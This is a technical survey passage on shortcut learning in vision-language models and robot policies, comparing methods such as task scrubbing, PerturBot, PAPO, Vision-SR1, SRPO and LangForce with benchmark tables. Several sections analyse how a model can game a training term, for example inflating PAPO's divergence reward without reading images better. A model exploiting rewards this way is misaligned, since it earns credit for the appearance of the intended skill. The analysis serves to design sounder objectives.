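Hiding the cameras isn't a good solution because the robot needs them to see where things are. It is meant to use vision to decide how to move, but not to decide which task to do.

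### Task scrubbing

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, try to weaken only the unintended use of vision. Their method, *task scrubbing*, trains a small classifier to identify the task from the policy's visual features, and updates the visual part of the policy in the opposite direction to make the classifier fail. The visual signs of the task keep changing during training, while the instruction remains a stable guide to it.

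The main test used two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, so a policy could identify the task from the angle and ignore the instruction. The researchers then swapped the angles and recorded how often the policy completed the instructed task and how often it attempted the task originally filmed from that angle. Both rates are averages over three runs.

| Model and training | Completes the instructed task, angles swapped | Attempts the task that matches the angle | Success with the usual angles |
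|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, ordinary | 10% | 0% | 62% |
| SmolVLA, scrubbing | 73% | 0% | 74% |
| π0, ordinary | 0% | 99% | 70% |
| π0, scrubbing | 48% | 0% | 69% |
| π0.5, ordinary | 0% | 100% | 66% |
| π0.5, scrubbing | 28% | 28% | 45% |

Scrubbing eliminated the shortcut in π0 without reducing ordinary performance. It failed in one of the three π0.5 runs, where the policy still followed the camera angle about 90% of the time. SmolVLA, a smaller model, never followed the angle, but scrubbing still improved its performance by 63 points, so scrubbing must also help in some way that the shortcut rate doesn't measure.

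Gerigk and colleagues chose the scrubbing strength for each model partly by how well the model did with swapped angles, which probably makes these results somewhat optimistic. They reused these strengths on a real robot that had to place a cup on the left or right. In training, the cup's color and a towel in the background both indicated the side. When they reversed these cues, a variant of SmolVLA always followed the cues after ordinary training and always followed the instruction after scrubbing. Each condition had one training run and 40 trials with reversed cues.

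A simple classifier trained after scrubbing could still identify the task from the visual features, so scrubbing doesn't remove the visual information. Directly penalizing attention to the image greatly increased the measured influence of language on the policy's internal states, but π0 still attempted the wrong task 68% of the time. All the tests involved just two tasks, so they don't establish how scrubbing works for a robot with hundreds.

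### Distractors, captions and failed attempts

Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *PerturBot*, change the demonstrations instead of the policy's features. They add three kinds of training data:

- **Distractors:** images from the camera on the robot's wrist contain an extra object, placed so that the recorded movement is still correct.
- **Captions:** some instructions describe the recorded action in more detail, such as which hand grasps which mug and by what part.
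- **Other movements:** random motions and failed attempts appear with instructions that describe what the robot actually did.

They fine-tuned π0.5 to put a named object in a named container and tested it on 50 new layouts. In separate tests, they checked whether an object near the wrist camera diverted the robot and whether the robot lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing.

| Training | Success | Diverted by a distractor | Lifts after an empty grasp |
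|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Noise and dropout | 44% | 60% | 82% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Distractors only | 52% | 36% | 80% |
| Captions only | 54% | 62% | 78% |
| Other movements only | 56% | 64% | 44% |
| All three | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Removing the wrist camera made the robot hardest to distract but also took away information it needed. When the instruction named the object near the camera, the robot without a wrist camera selected it 48% of the time, compared with 90% for PerturBot. Random corruption hardly helped, but adding plausible distractors did.

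The altered examples must still have the right answer. When the researchers placed distractors anywhere, including in the path of the recorded movement, success fell to 40%. If a distractor was in that path, the demonstration trained the robot to reach through it.

To measure reliance on instructions, the researchers compared the policy's planned movements before and after two kinds of edit. Rewording an instruction shouldn't change the movement, but naming a different object should change it in a known way. If $R$ is the size of the unwanted change and $S$ the share of the required change that the policy makes, the score is

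$$F=\frac{2S(1-R)}{S+(1-R)}$$

A policy that ignores the instruction has $R=0$ and $S=0$, so it scores 0. Detailed captions raised the score for language from 0.24 to 0.47, while paraphrases raised it only to 0.28. Extra text of the same length but irrelevant to the decision raised it to 0.30. The improvement therefore came mainly from details that matched the action.

Liu and colleagues also point out that changing the inputs can't supply an action missing from the data. If every demonstration lifts the gripper after closing it, new captions or camera images won't add an example of what to do after an empty grasp. The failed attempts helped because they contained different movements, but relabeling them couldn't create a recovery that nobody had recorded.

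PerturBot reached 48% success with 125 demonstrations, matching ordinary training on 1,000. This comparison doesn't count the extra recordings and captions, so it overstates how much less data PerturBot needs. With 50 layouts, the success rates in the table have 95% intervals of roughly 10 to 14 points on either side.

### Learning to move before learning instructions

*APT* (action expert pretraining) hides the intended input at the start of training. In many robot models, a pretrained vision-language model processes the images and instruction, and a new network, the *action expert*, turns the result into movements. Xu and colleagues argue that the action expert quickly learns visual shortcuts and that its errors then damage the pretrained model's language abilities.

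They first train the action expert on images and movements without instructions. They then add the instructions, insert new layers and train the whole policy. The approach follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\propto\pi(a\mid v)\,p(\ell\mid v,a)$$

Here $v$ is the scene, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the action. The action expert first learns $\pi(a\mid v)$, the range of movements that make sense in a scene. The instruction then selects among them.

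When a scene contains several objects that the robot could pick up, vision can't predict which one it will take, so some error remains for the instruction to reduce. This leaves room for the policy to learn from the instruction, although blocking would seem to predict the opposite result because the policy learns to act from vision first.

The clearest comparison used the same model with and without the early stage, on simulated pick-and-place tasks.

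| Training | Familiar objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Action expert first | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% |

On the LIBERO-PRO tasks that named a different object, the two-stage model succeeded about 28% of the time. It averaged 27% across all LIBERO-PRO tests, compared with 11% for π0.5 and 14% for LangForce, a method that directly encourages dependence on the instruction. On a real robot, it succeeded in 28 of 40 trials with new objects, containers and surroundings, while π0.5 succeeded in 16. Those two models differ in design and pretraining, so the early stage may not account for the whole gap.

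### Hiding the dominant input on a real robot

In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested whether hiding the dominant input helps a robot cope when its cameras fail. The robot received images, instructions and motor currents, which indicate how hard it is pushing. At each training step, the method found the input that received the most attention and hid it in up to 60% of the next step's examples, a share that returned to zero before training ended. The method also added a small reward for spreading attention evenly.

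In the comparison condition, the researchers hid a randomly chosen input during training and left out the reward for even attention. They tested each policy five times on each of six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel. In the camera-failure test, the policy lost all its images 10% of the times it planned its next movements.

| Training | Successes, cameras working | Successes, cameras failing |
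|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout and even attention | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Targeted dropout kept the robot working through brief camera failures but didn't improve its performance under normal conditions. The robot never closed the zipper when trained this way, but did so in three of five trials after ordinary training.

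The poor result for random dropout is hard to attribute to which input was hidden. At the highest dropout rate, targeted dropout hid vision in about 31% of examples and random dropout in about 20%, so the more successful policy trained without vision more often. The reward for even attention may explain much of the difference, since it had balanced attention among the three inputs before any dropout began. Shikada and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate these effects.

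Gradient size, like attention, can guide which input to hide. *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) sets higher dropout rates for inputs that produce larger gradients during training.

### Missing inputs and contradictory ones

*Seeing What Should Be Heard* directly compares modality dropout with altered content, using supervised training. The model answers questions about sound, such as whether a cello is playing, while also seeing an image. In ordinary clips, the instrument on screen is usually the one playing, so the model can often answer from the image alone.

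The method takes two clips with different answers to the same question and combines each image with each soundtrack. For a question about sound, the soundtrack determines the correct label for all four combinations. Each image therefore appears once with each answer and doesn't help the model choose between them. Training also includes questions about images, labeled according to the image, so the model has to learn to use the question to decide which input to rely on.

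The researchers measured reliance by replacing the image and the sound one at a time and calculating the image's share of their combined effect on the answer. The ideal share is zero for questions about sound. These results cover 128 groups of questions not used in training.

| Training | Image's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Before | 0.56 |
| Modality dropout | 0.40 |
| Swapped inputs, with a mismatch as the answer to report | 0.42 |
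| Swaps in one direction only | 0.28 |
| All four combinations | 0.21 |

Dropout achieved less than half the reduction that the full set of combinations did. When the image and sound disagreed, the model trained with dropout also followed the sound 17.6 percentage points less often. Teaching the model to report mismatches worked no better than dropout, so the labels had to follow the intended channel in addition to the inputs disagreeing.

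Adding the same combinations to reinforcement learning lowered the image's share by only 0.02. One reason may be that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. When the researchers kept that reasoning fixed and swapped the image or sound, the final answer depended much more on the reasoning than on either input. They also considered rewarding responses whose preferred answer changed with the sound but not with the image, but none of the 716 responses they checked would have earned the reward.

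EchoSpec and Du and colleagues' video method used altered inputs successfully in reinforcement learning, so the failure may be specific to this setup. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't undo the supervised repair. The image's share of the effect was unchanged after 8,274 further steps of GRPO.

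## Can the training objective pay only for the intended input?

Instead of changing the training examples, researchers can add a term to the objective that rewards the model for depending on the intended input. Early examples are MDPO's image comparison and Xu's penalty on answers that stay the same when frames are shuffled. Later methods measure dependence from the model's own probabilities or from text it generates, so they need no new labels. All of these methods reward an effect that correct use of the intended input would have, but a model can often produce that effect in another way, so none of them rewards only correct use.

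### Paying for a difference

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, introduced a method called PAPO. For each response $o$ that the model writes about an image $I$ and a question $q$, PAPO covers about 60% of the image with small black squares and calculates how likely the same response would have been. The objective is

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(o\mid q,I)\,\|\,\pi(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})\big]-\eta_1 H[\pi]-\eta_2 H[\pi_{\text{mask}}]$$

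The second term is the KL divergence, which is large when the real and masked images lead to very different probabilities. The last two terms penalize entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, one for the real image and one for the masked image.

The divergence term gives the model a training signal even when every answer in a group earns the same reward. If the answers are all right because of the wording, the term still rewards the model for depending on the image. If they are all wrong, it can strengthen the model's dependence on an image it is misreading. A second version of PAPO builds on DAPO, which discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

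The extra calculation lengthened each training step by 19% for a 3B model and 42% for a 7B model.

### How a model can exploit the term

Suppose a question has two options, and the model assigns the right one a probability of 90% with the real image. If it assigns that option 50% with the masked image, the divergence is 0.37. At 1% the divergence is 3.8, and at one in a million it is 12.1. The divergence term has no upper limit, while the reward for a right answer is at most 1. A model can therefore keep increasing the training objective by changing how it responds to masked images, without getting better at reading real ones.

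The paper's formula for estimating the divergence adds a second loophole. A response that is $r$ times as likely with the real image as with the masked one contributes $r-\log r-1$ to the divergence term. This is 6.7 when $r$ is 10 and 1.4 when $r$ is 0.1, so a response can add to the term even if the real image makes it less likely.

In practice, training with $\gamma=0.02$ and no entropy terms failed in a cruder way, and the 7B model began to write irrelevant words and numbers in its solutions. GPT-4.1-mini rated its responses about 18% less relevant than those of a model trained with plain GRPO, and the divergence varied 8.4 times as much from token to token. Meanwhile, the model's entropy rose with both images. A likely explanation is that a model with widely spread probabilities often writes improbable tokens, whose probabilities can differ greatly between the two images for no useful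 reason.

The entropy terms penalize that behavior. Penalizing entropy with the real image prevented the collapse, while penalizing it only with the masked image just delayed it. Penalizing both gave the best results. But at $\gamma=0.04$ the 3B model collapsed even with both penalties, and it averaged 34.4% on the benchmarks, compared with 47.9% for plain GRPO.

The penalty on the masked image also has the side effect of penalizing uncertainty, even though a model that can't see most of a picture should be unsure of the answer.

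### Four models with different habits

The following example shows how a model can be sensitive to an image without using it correctly. Each model chooses among four options, and the divergence is calculated only over those options.

| Model | With the real image | With the masked image | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads correctly, guesses when masked | 97% on the right option | 25% on each option | 1.22 |
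| Misreads, guesses when masked | 97% on a wrong option | 25% on each option | 1.22 |
| Reads correctly, uses what is still visible | 97% on the right option | 55% on the right option | 0.47 |
| Reads correctly, confidently wrong when masked | 97% on the right option | 97% on a wrong option | 4.39 |

The first two models get the same amount from the divergence term. Only the reward for correct answers favors the first, and only if the second sometimes samples the right answer. The third gets the least from the divergence term because it makes good use of the part of the image that is still visible. The fourth gets the most, and the penalty on masked entropy favors it further.

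A model could also learn to respond to the black squares themselves rather than to what they hide. Separating the first two models directly requires training with a second input that has its own right answer, as in Du and colleagues' paired videos.

### How much PAPO adds

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models on ViRL39K and averaged their accuracy over nine test sets.

| Model and algorithm | Plain RL | PAPO |
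|---|---|---|
| 3B, GRPO | 47.9% | 49.9% |
| 7B, GRPO | 58.8% | 61.7% |
| 3B, DAPO | 52.4% | 55.2% |
| 7B, DAPO | 55.0% | 63.2% |

The paper's headline relative gain of 17.5% comes from the last row, but the plain DAPO run had collapsed late in training. When Wang and colleagues added an ordinary entropy penalty to DAPO, it reached 62.3%, so PAPO's advantage over this more stable baseline was about 0.9 points.

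About three-fifths of the 7B gain over GRPO also comes from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The other eight scores rose by an average of 1.3 points. A PAPO run that collapsed late in training scored even higher on counting, at 92.5%.

Another comparison used GRPO without its penalty for drifting from the reference model. Removing the penalty alone raised the 7B average to 61.3%, and adding PAPO raised it only to 61.5%. For the 3B model, adding PAPO raised the average from 50.2% to 53.2%, which is better evidence that the image term itself can help.

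The researchers also re-examined 60 questions that the GRPO model had got wrong by misreading the image. The PAPO model answered 41% of them correctly. Some of that improvement would probably appear if the GRPO model tried again, because the researchers had selected questions it had failed.

In a test that attached pictures of random noise to text-only questions, PAPO showed little sign of making a model depend on useless images. The 7B model scored 50.6% after PAPO and 50.8% after GRPO.

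### Separating content from disturbance

The training method in *Thinking with Deltas* adds a third version of each image. Gao and colleagues reward the model for responding differently when patches are missing, and for responding in the same way when the image contains noise that leaves its content recognizable:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}+\lambda_1 D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{mask}}]-\lambda_2 D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\|\pi_{\text{noise}}]-\lambda_3\big(H[\pi_{\text{mask}}]+H[\pi_{\text{noise}}]\big)$$

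The researchers set $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_3$ to 0.05. The noise term penalizes a model for reacting to every disturbance, which PAPO would reward. It doesn't stop a model from reacting specifically to black squares, and it doesn't penalize a model that misreads the clean and noisy images in the same way.

The noise term can even discourage a model from using small details, because ignoring them is one way to keep its answers stable. Results on medical images fit this concern. With the noise term alone, the 7B model averaged 73.0% under weak noise but 70.1% under strong noise, slightly below plain GRPO's 70.4%.

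The full method did considerably better with settings chosen for each subject.

| 7B model | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0% | 70.4% |
| PAPO | 63.7% | 72.4% |
| Masked and noisy images | 65.2% | 76.4% |

The mathematics comparison may not be fair. Gao and colleagues report that they retrained every baseline, but all 12 of their mathematics scores for PAPO, across both model sizes, are within 0.1 points of the scores that Wang and colleagues published. Separate training runs would rarely match so closely. If the scores are the published ones, PAPO was trained for two passes through the data and the new method for three.

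Gao and colleagues also tested GRPO and DAPO without images, but not their own method, so its higher scores don't establish that it relies more on images. The method needs two extra calculations for each response, one for each altered image. A training step took about 1,000 to 2,000 seconds on four A800 processors, but the paper gives no time for plain GRPO on the same processors.

### A description that replaces the image

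Another way to check whether a model has used an image is to ask what it saw. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-SR1*, have the model write a description $c$ of the image, then its reasoning, then the answer. The same model next receives the question and the description without the image. The description earns

$$r_{\text{visual}}=\begin{cases}1&\text{if the model answers correctly from } q \text{ and } c\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

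This is a stricter test than divergence, because a description of the wrong chart usually leads to a wrong answer. The method calculates GRPO advantages separately for the two attempts, so the model can earn credit for a good description even if its first answer was wrong.

The reward still doesn't require the description to come from the image. The model can answer 90 of the 100 chart questions from the wording, so an empty description would earn the visual reward on those 90. The model could also work out an answer from the wording and write it into the description, where the second attempt could use it. Keeping only questions that the wording doesn't answer, much as FaithTwI keeps questions that need a crop, would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

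The researchers compared Vision-SR1 with RL on the same 47,000 examples that rewarded only the answer. These are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Base model | Before RL | Answer reward only | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Li and colleagues checked whether shortcuts became less common by counting right answers whose descriptions were not enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer the question. For the 7B model, the paper reports an average rate of 9.8% with the visual reward and 10.1% without it, but the simple average of the seven benchmark rates is 8.7% in both cases. For the 3B model, the simple averages are 8.4% with the reward and 9.1% without it. The visual reward raised accuracy somewhat, but these results provide little evidence that it reduced shortcuts.

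In the researchers' timing test, 20 training steps for a 7B model took about 13 hours instead of 10.5, an increase of 24%. The method needs no separate reward model.

### Credit for individual tokens

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the token describes the image or is part of a calculation. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides each response into a description and the reasoning that follows, and gives the two parts different kinds of credit.

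An experiment on untrained models shows why this might help. Masking the image lowered the log-probability of description tokens by 0.20 to 0.29 on average, but it lowered that of reasoning tokens by less than 0.05, because the models could still use the description. Removing the description lowered the log-probability of reasoning tokens by 0.13 to 0.27.

The method, SRPO, gives each token $t$ a score $\delta_t$. For a description token, $\delta_t$ is its log-probability with the real image minus its log-probability with a masked one. For a reasoning token, it is the log-probability with the description minus the log-probability without it. If the whole response has advantage $A$, the token's advantage is $A\,w_t$, where

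$$r_t=\exp\big(\mathrm{sign}(A)\,\delta_t\big),\qquad w_t=\mathrm{clip}\big(1+0.5\,(r_t-\bar r),\;0.8,\;1.2\big)$$

and $\bar r$ is the average of $r_t$ over the response. Suppose a description token in a right answer is 1.5 times as likely with the real image as with the masked one, and the average is 1.2. Its weight is 1.15, so the update reinforces it 15% more than usual.

This avoids the unbounded term in PAPO's objective. A token's weight can change by at most 20%, and training treats the weights as fixed numbers, so the model can't directly raise its objective by changing its response to masked images.

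The method has a weakness when the answer is wrong. The sign of $A$ then reverses the scores, so tokens that depend on the image are penalized less. Suppose a model misreads a 6 on a chart as an 8, and would have been much less likely to write 8 with the chart masked. The method penalizes the 8 less than tokens that had nothing to do with the image, even though the misreading caused the error.

Jiang and colleagues tested their method against the other methods on nine benchmarks, using models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained the GRPO, DAPO and SRPO versions on the same data and downloaded the remaining models.

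| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 49.63 |
| Vision-SR1 | 49.42 |
| GRPO | 50.81 |
| PAPO with GRPO | 51.56 |
| DAPO | 52.25 |
| PAPO with DAPO | 52.49 |
| SRPO without its uncertainty penalty | 50.70 |
| SRPO | 54.96 |

Vision-SR1 and PAPO look less impressive here than in their own papers, although their training data or settings differed. Jiang and colleagues also trained PAPO themselves on Qwen3-VL-8B. It scored 58.09 with GRPO, compared with 58.02 for GRPO alone, and 58.59 with DAPO, compared with 59.16 for DAPO alone.

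SRPO has the highest score, but its objective also includes a penalty on improbable tokens, and without that penalty it does no better than GRPO. The penalty alone can't explain SRPO's score, because versions that kept it but dropped the credit for descriptions or for reasoning scored only 51.63 and 50.84, respectively. A comparison with DAPO plus the same penalty is missing, and it matters because a similar penalty had closed most of the gap between DAPO and PAPO.

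SRPO did best with the original images on three benchmarks and worst when the images were masked or swapped. Jiang and colleagues note that this doesn't establish better perception, because damaged images might disrupt the model more easily. They had two other models check its descriptions of 100 images from each benchmark. SRPO's descriptions covered 2 to 5 percentage points more of the relevant facts than DAPO's, and 3 to 14 points fewer of its responses contained a visual error. This is more direct evidence that the model uses images correctly than a fall in accuracy is, although some of the differences amount to only a few responses.

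SRPO has to rescore each response with a masked image and without its description. One run took 17.7 hours on eight H20 processors, but there is no comparable time for GRPO.

### Actions that depend on the instruction

For robots, the neglected input is usually the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with and without instructions.

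| Part of LIBERO | Success, trained with instructions | Success, trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

Only the Goal tasks use the same scene for several instructions. Ordinary training taught the robot to follow instructions on those tasks, at least in familiar scenes. In the other three parts, the robot hardly needed the instructions.

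LangForce aims to reward actions that the instruction makes more likely. For a scene $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and a demonstrated action $a$, the ideal quantity is

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid v,\ell)}{p(a\mid v)}=\log\frac{p(\ell\mid a,v)}{p(\ell\mid v)}$$

where $p(a\mid v)$ is a policy that sees only the scene. If the action has a probability of 80% with the instruction and 40% without it, the ratio is 2, or 1 bit.

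The earlier bound on robot instructions limits what this term can achieve. When both policies are accurate, the term's average over the training data is the conditional mutual information from that bound, which is 0 if every scene determines its instruction. A model could raise the term further only by making one of the probabilities inaccurate, for example by weakening the scene-only policy. Lian and colleagues call collecting more ambiguous scenes the fundamental solution.

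The version they trained departs from the ideal in an important way. It adds 64 learned tokens to the model, which collect information for the network that produces the movements. In one branch of training, these tokens come before the instruction and can see only the scene. In the other, they come after it and can see both. The model learns to predict the robot's movements from each branch, and also maximizes

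$$\log p(\ell\mid v,Q_v)-\log p(\ell\mid v)$$

$Q_v$ is the content of the tokens in the scene-only branch, and training treats the second part as a constant. Since $Q_v$ comes only from the scene, it can't contain any information about the instruction that isn't in the scene. The model can therefore raise this term by getting better at guessing the instruction from the scene, without making its movements depend on the instruction.

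The term may also help by giving the model practice with language. After robot training, an ordinary model answered a math problem with gibberish, while the LangForce model solved it.

Robots performed better with the full method, whatever the mechanism. On four simulated tasks, the ordinary model succeeded 55.2% of the time, the model with the extra tokens 57.5%, and the full method 66.5%. On a real robot, the full method moved the right vegetable in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary model in 71. With blocks of a color absent from training, the full method succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary model in 2. LangForce's lead over π0.5 in the LIBERO-PRO comparison described earlier was smaller.

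The second branch adds computation during training but none when the robot is in use. Lian and colleagues expect the extra training time to be small because both branches can share the image processing.

### Rewarding reasoning that matches the answer

Vision-SR1 and SRPO both try to improve the answer by improving what the model writes before it, which works only if the answer depends on that writing. In their study of RL-tuned vision-language models, Zhao and colleagues cut short the reasoning of five models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B by inserting an uninformative sentence. Across five sets of spatial questions, accuracy often rose, with changes ranging from −2.3 to +6.2 points. Much of what these models wrote was therefore unnecessary for their answers.

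The researchers then ran their own RL experiments and found that as training continued, accuracy rose but *faithfulness* fell, meaning that the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer less often. Adding examples with correct and misleading captions made the models more robust to misleading text but didn't stop faithfulness from falling.

A direct reward for faithfulness made the reasoning and the answer agree again. But when Zhao and colleagues combined this reward with the altered captions, training became unstable and risked collapsing into reliance on shortcuts, and the models gained little robustness.

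A reward for agreement between a model's reasoning and its answer doesn't depend on the image. Suppose a caption wrongly states that the right side of a car is facing the camera. A model that repeats this in its reasoning and then answers "right" is faithful in this sense, even though it has ignored the image. Copying the caption is one possible shortcut, though the models may not have learned it.

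In the earlier test with misleading opening statements, the models that stayed most accurate were also the ones whose reasoning most often contradicted their answers. They were right partly because their answers did not follow their reasoning. A reward for agreement between reasoning and answer discourages this, which suggests that the reward helps only if the model also learns to use the image to correct its reasoning.
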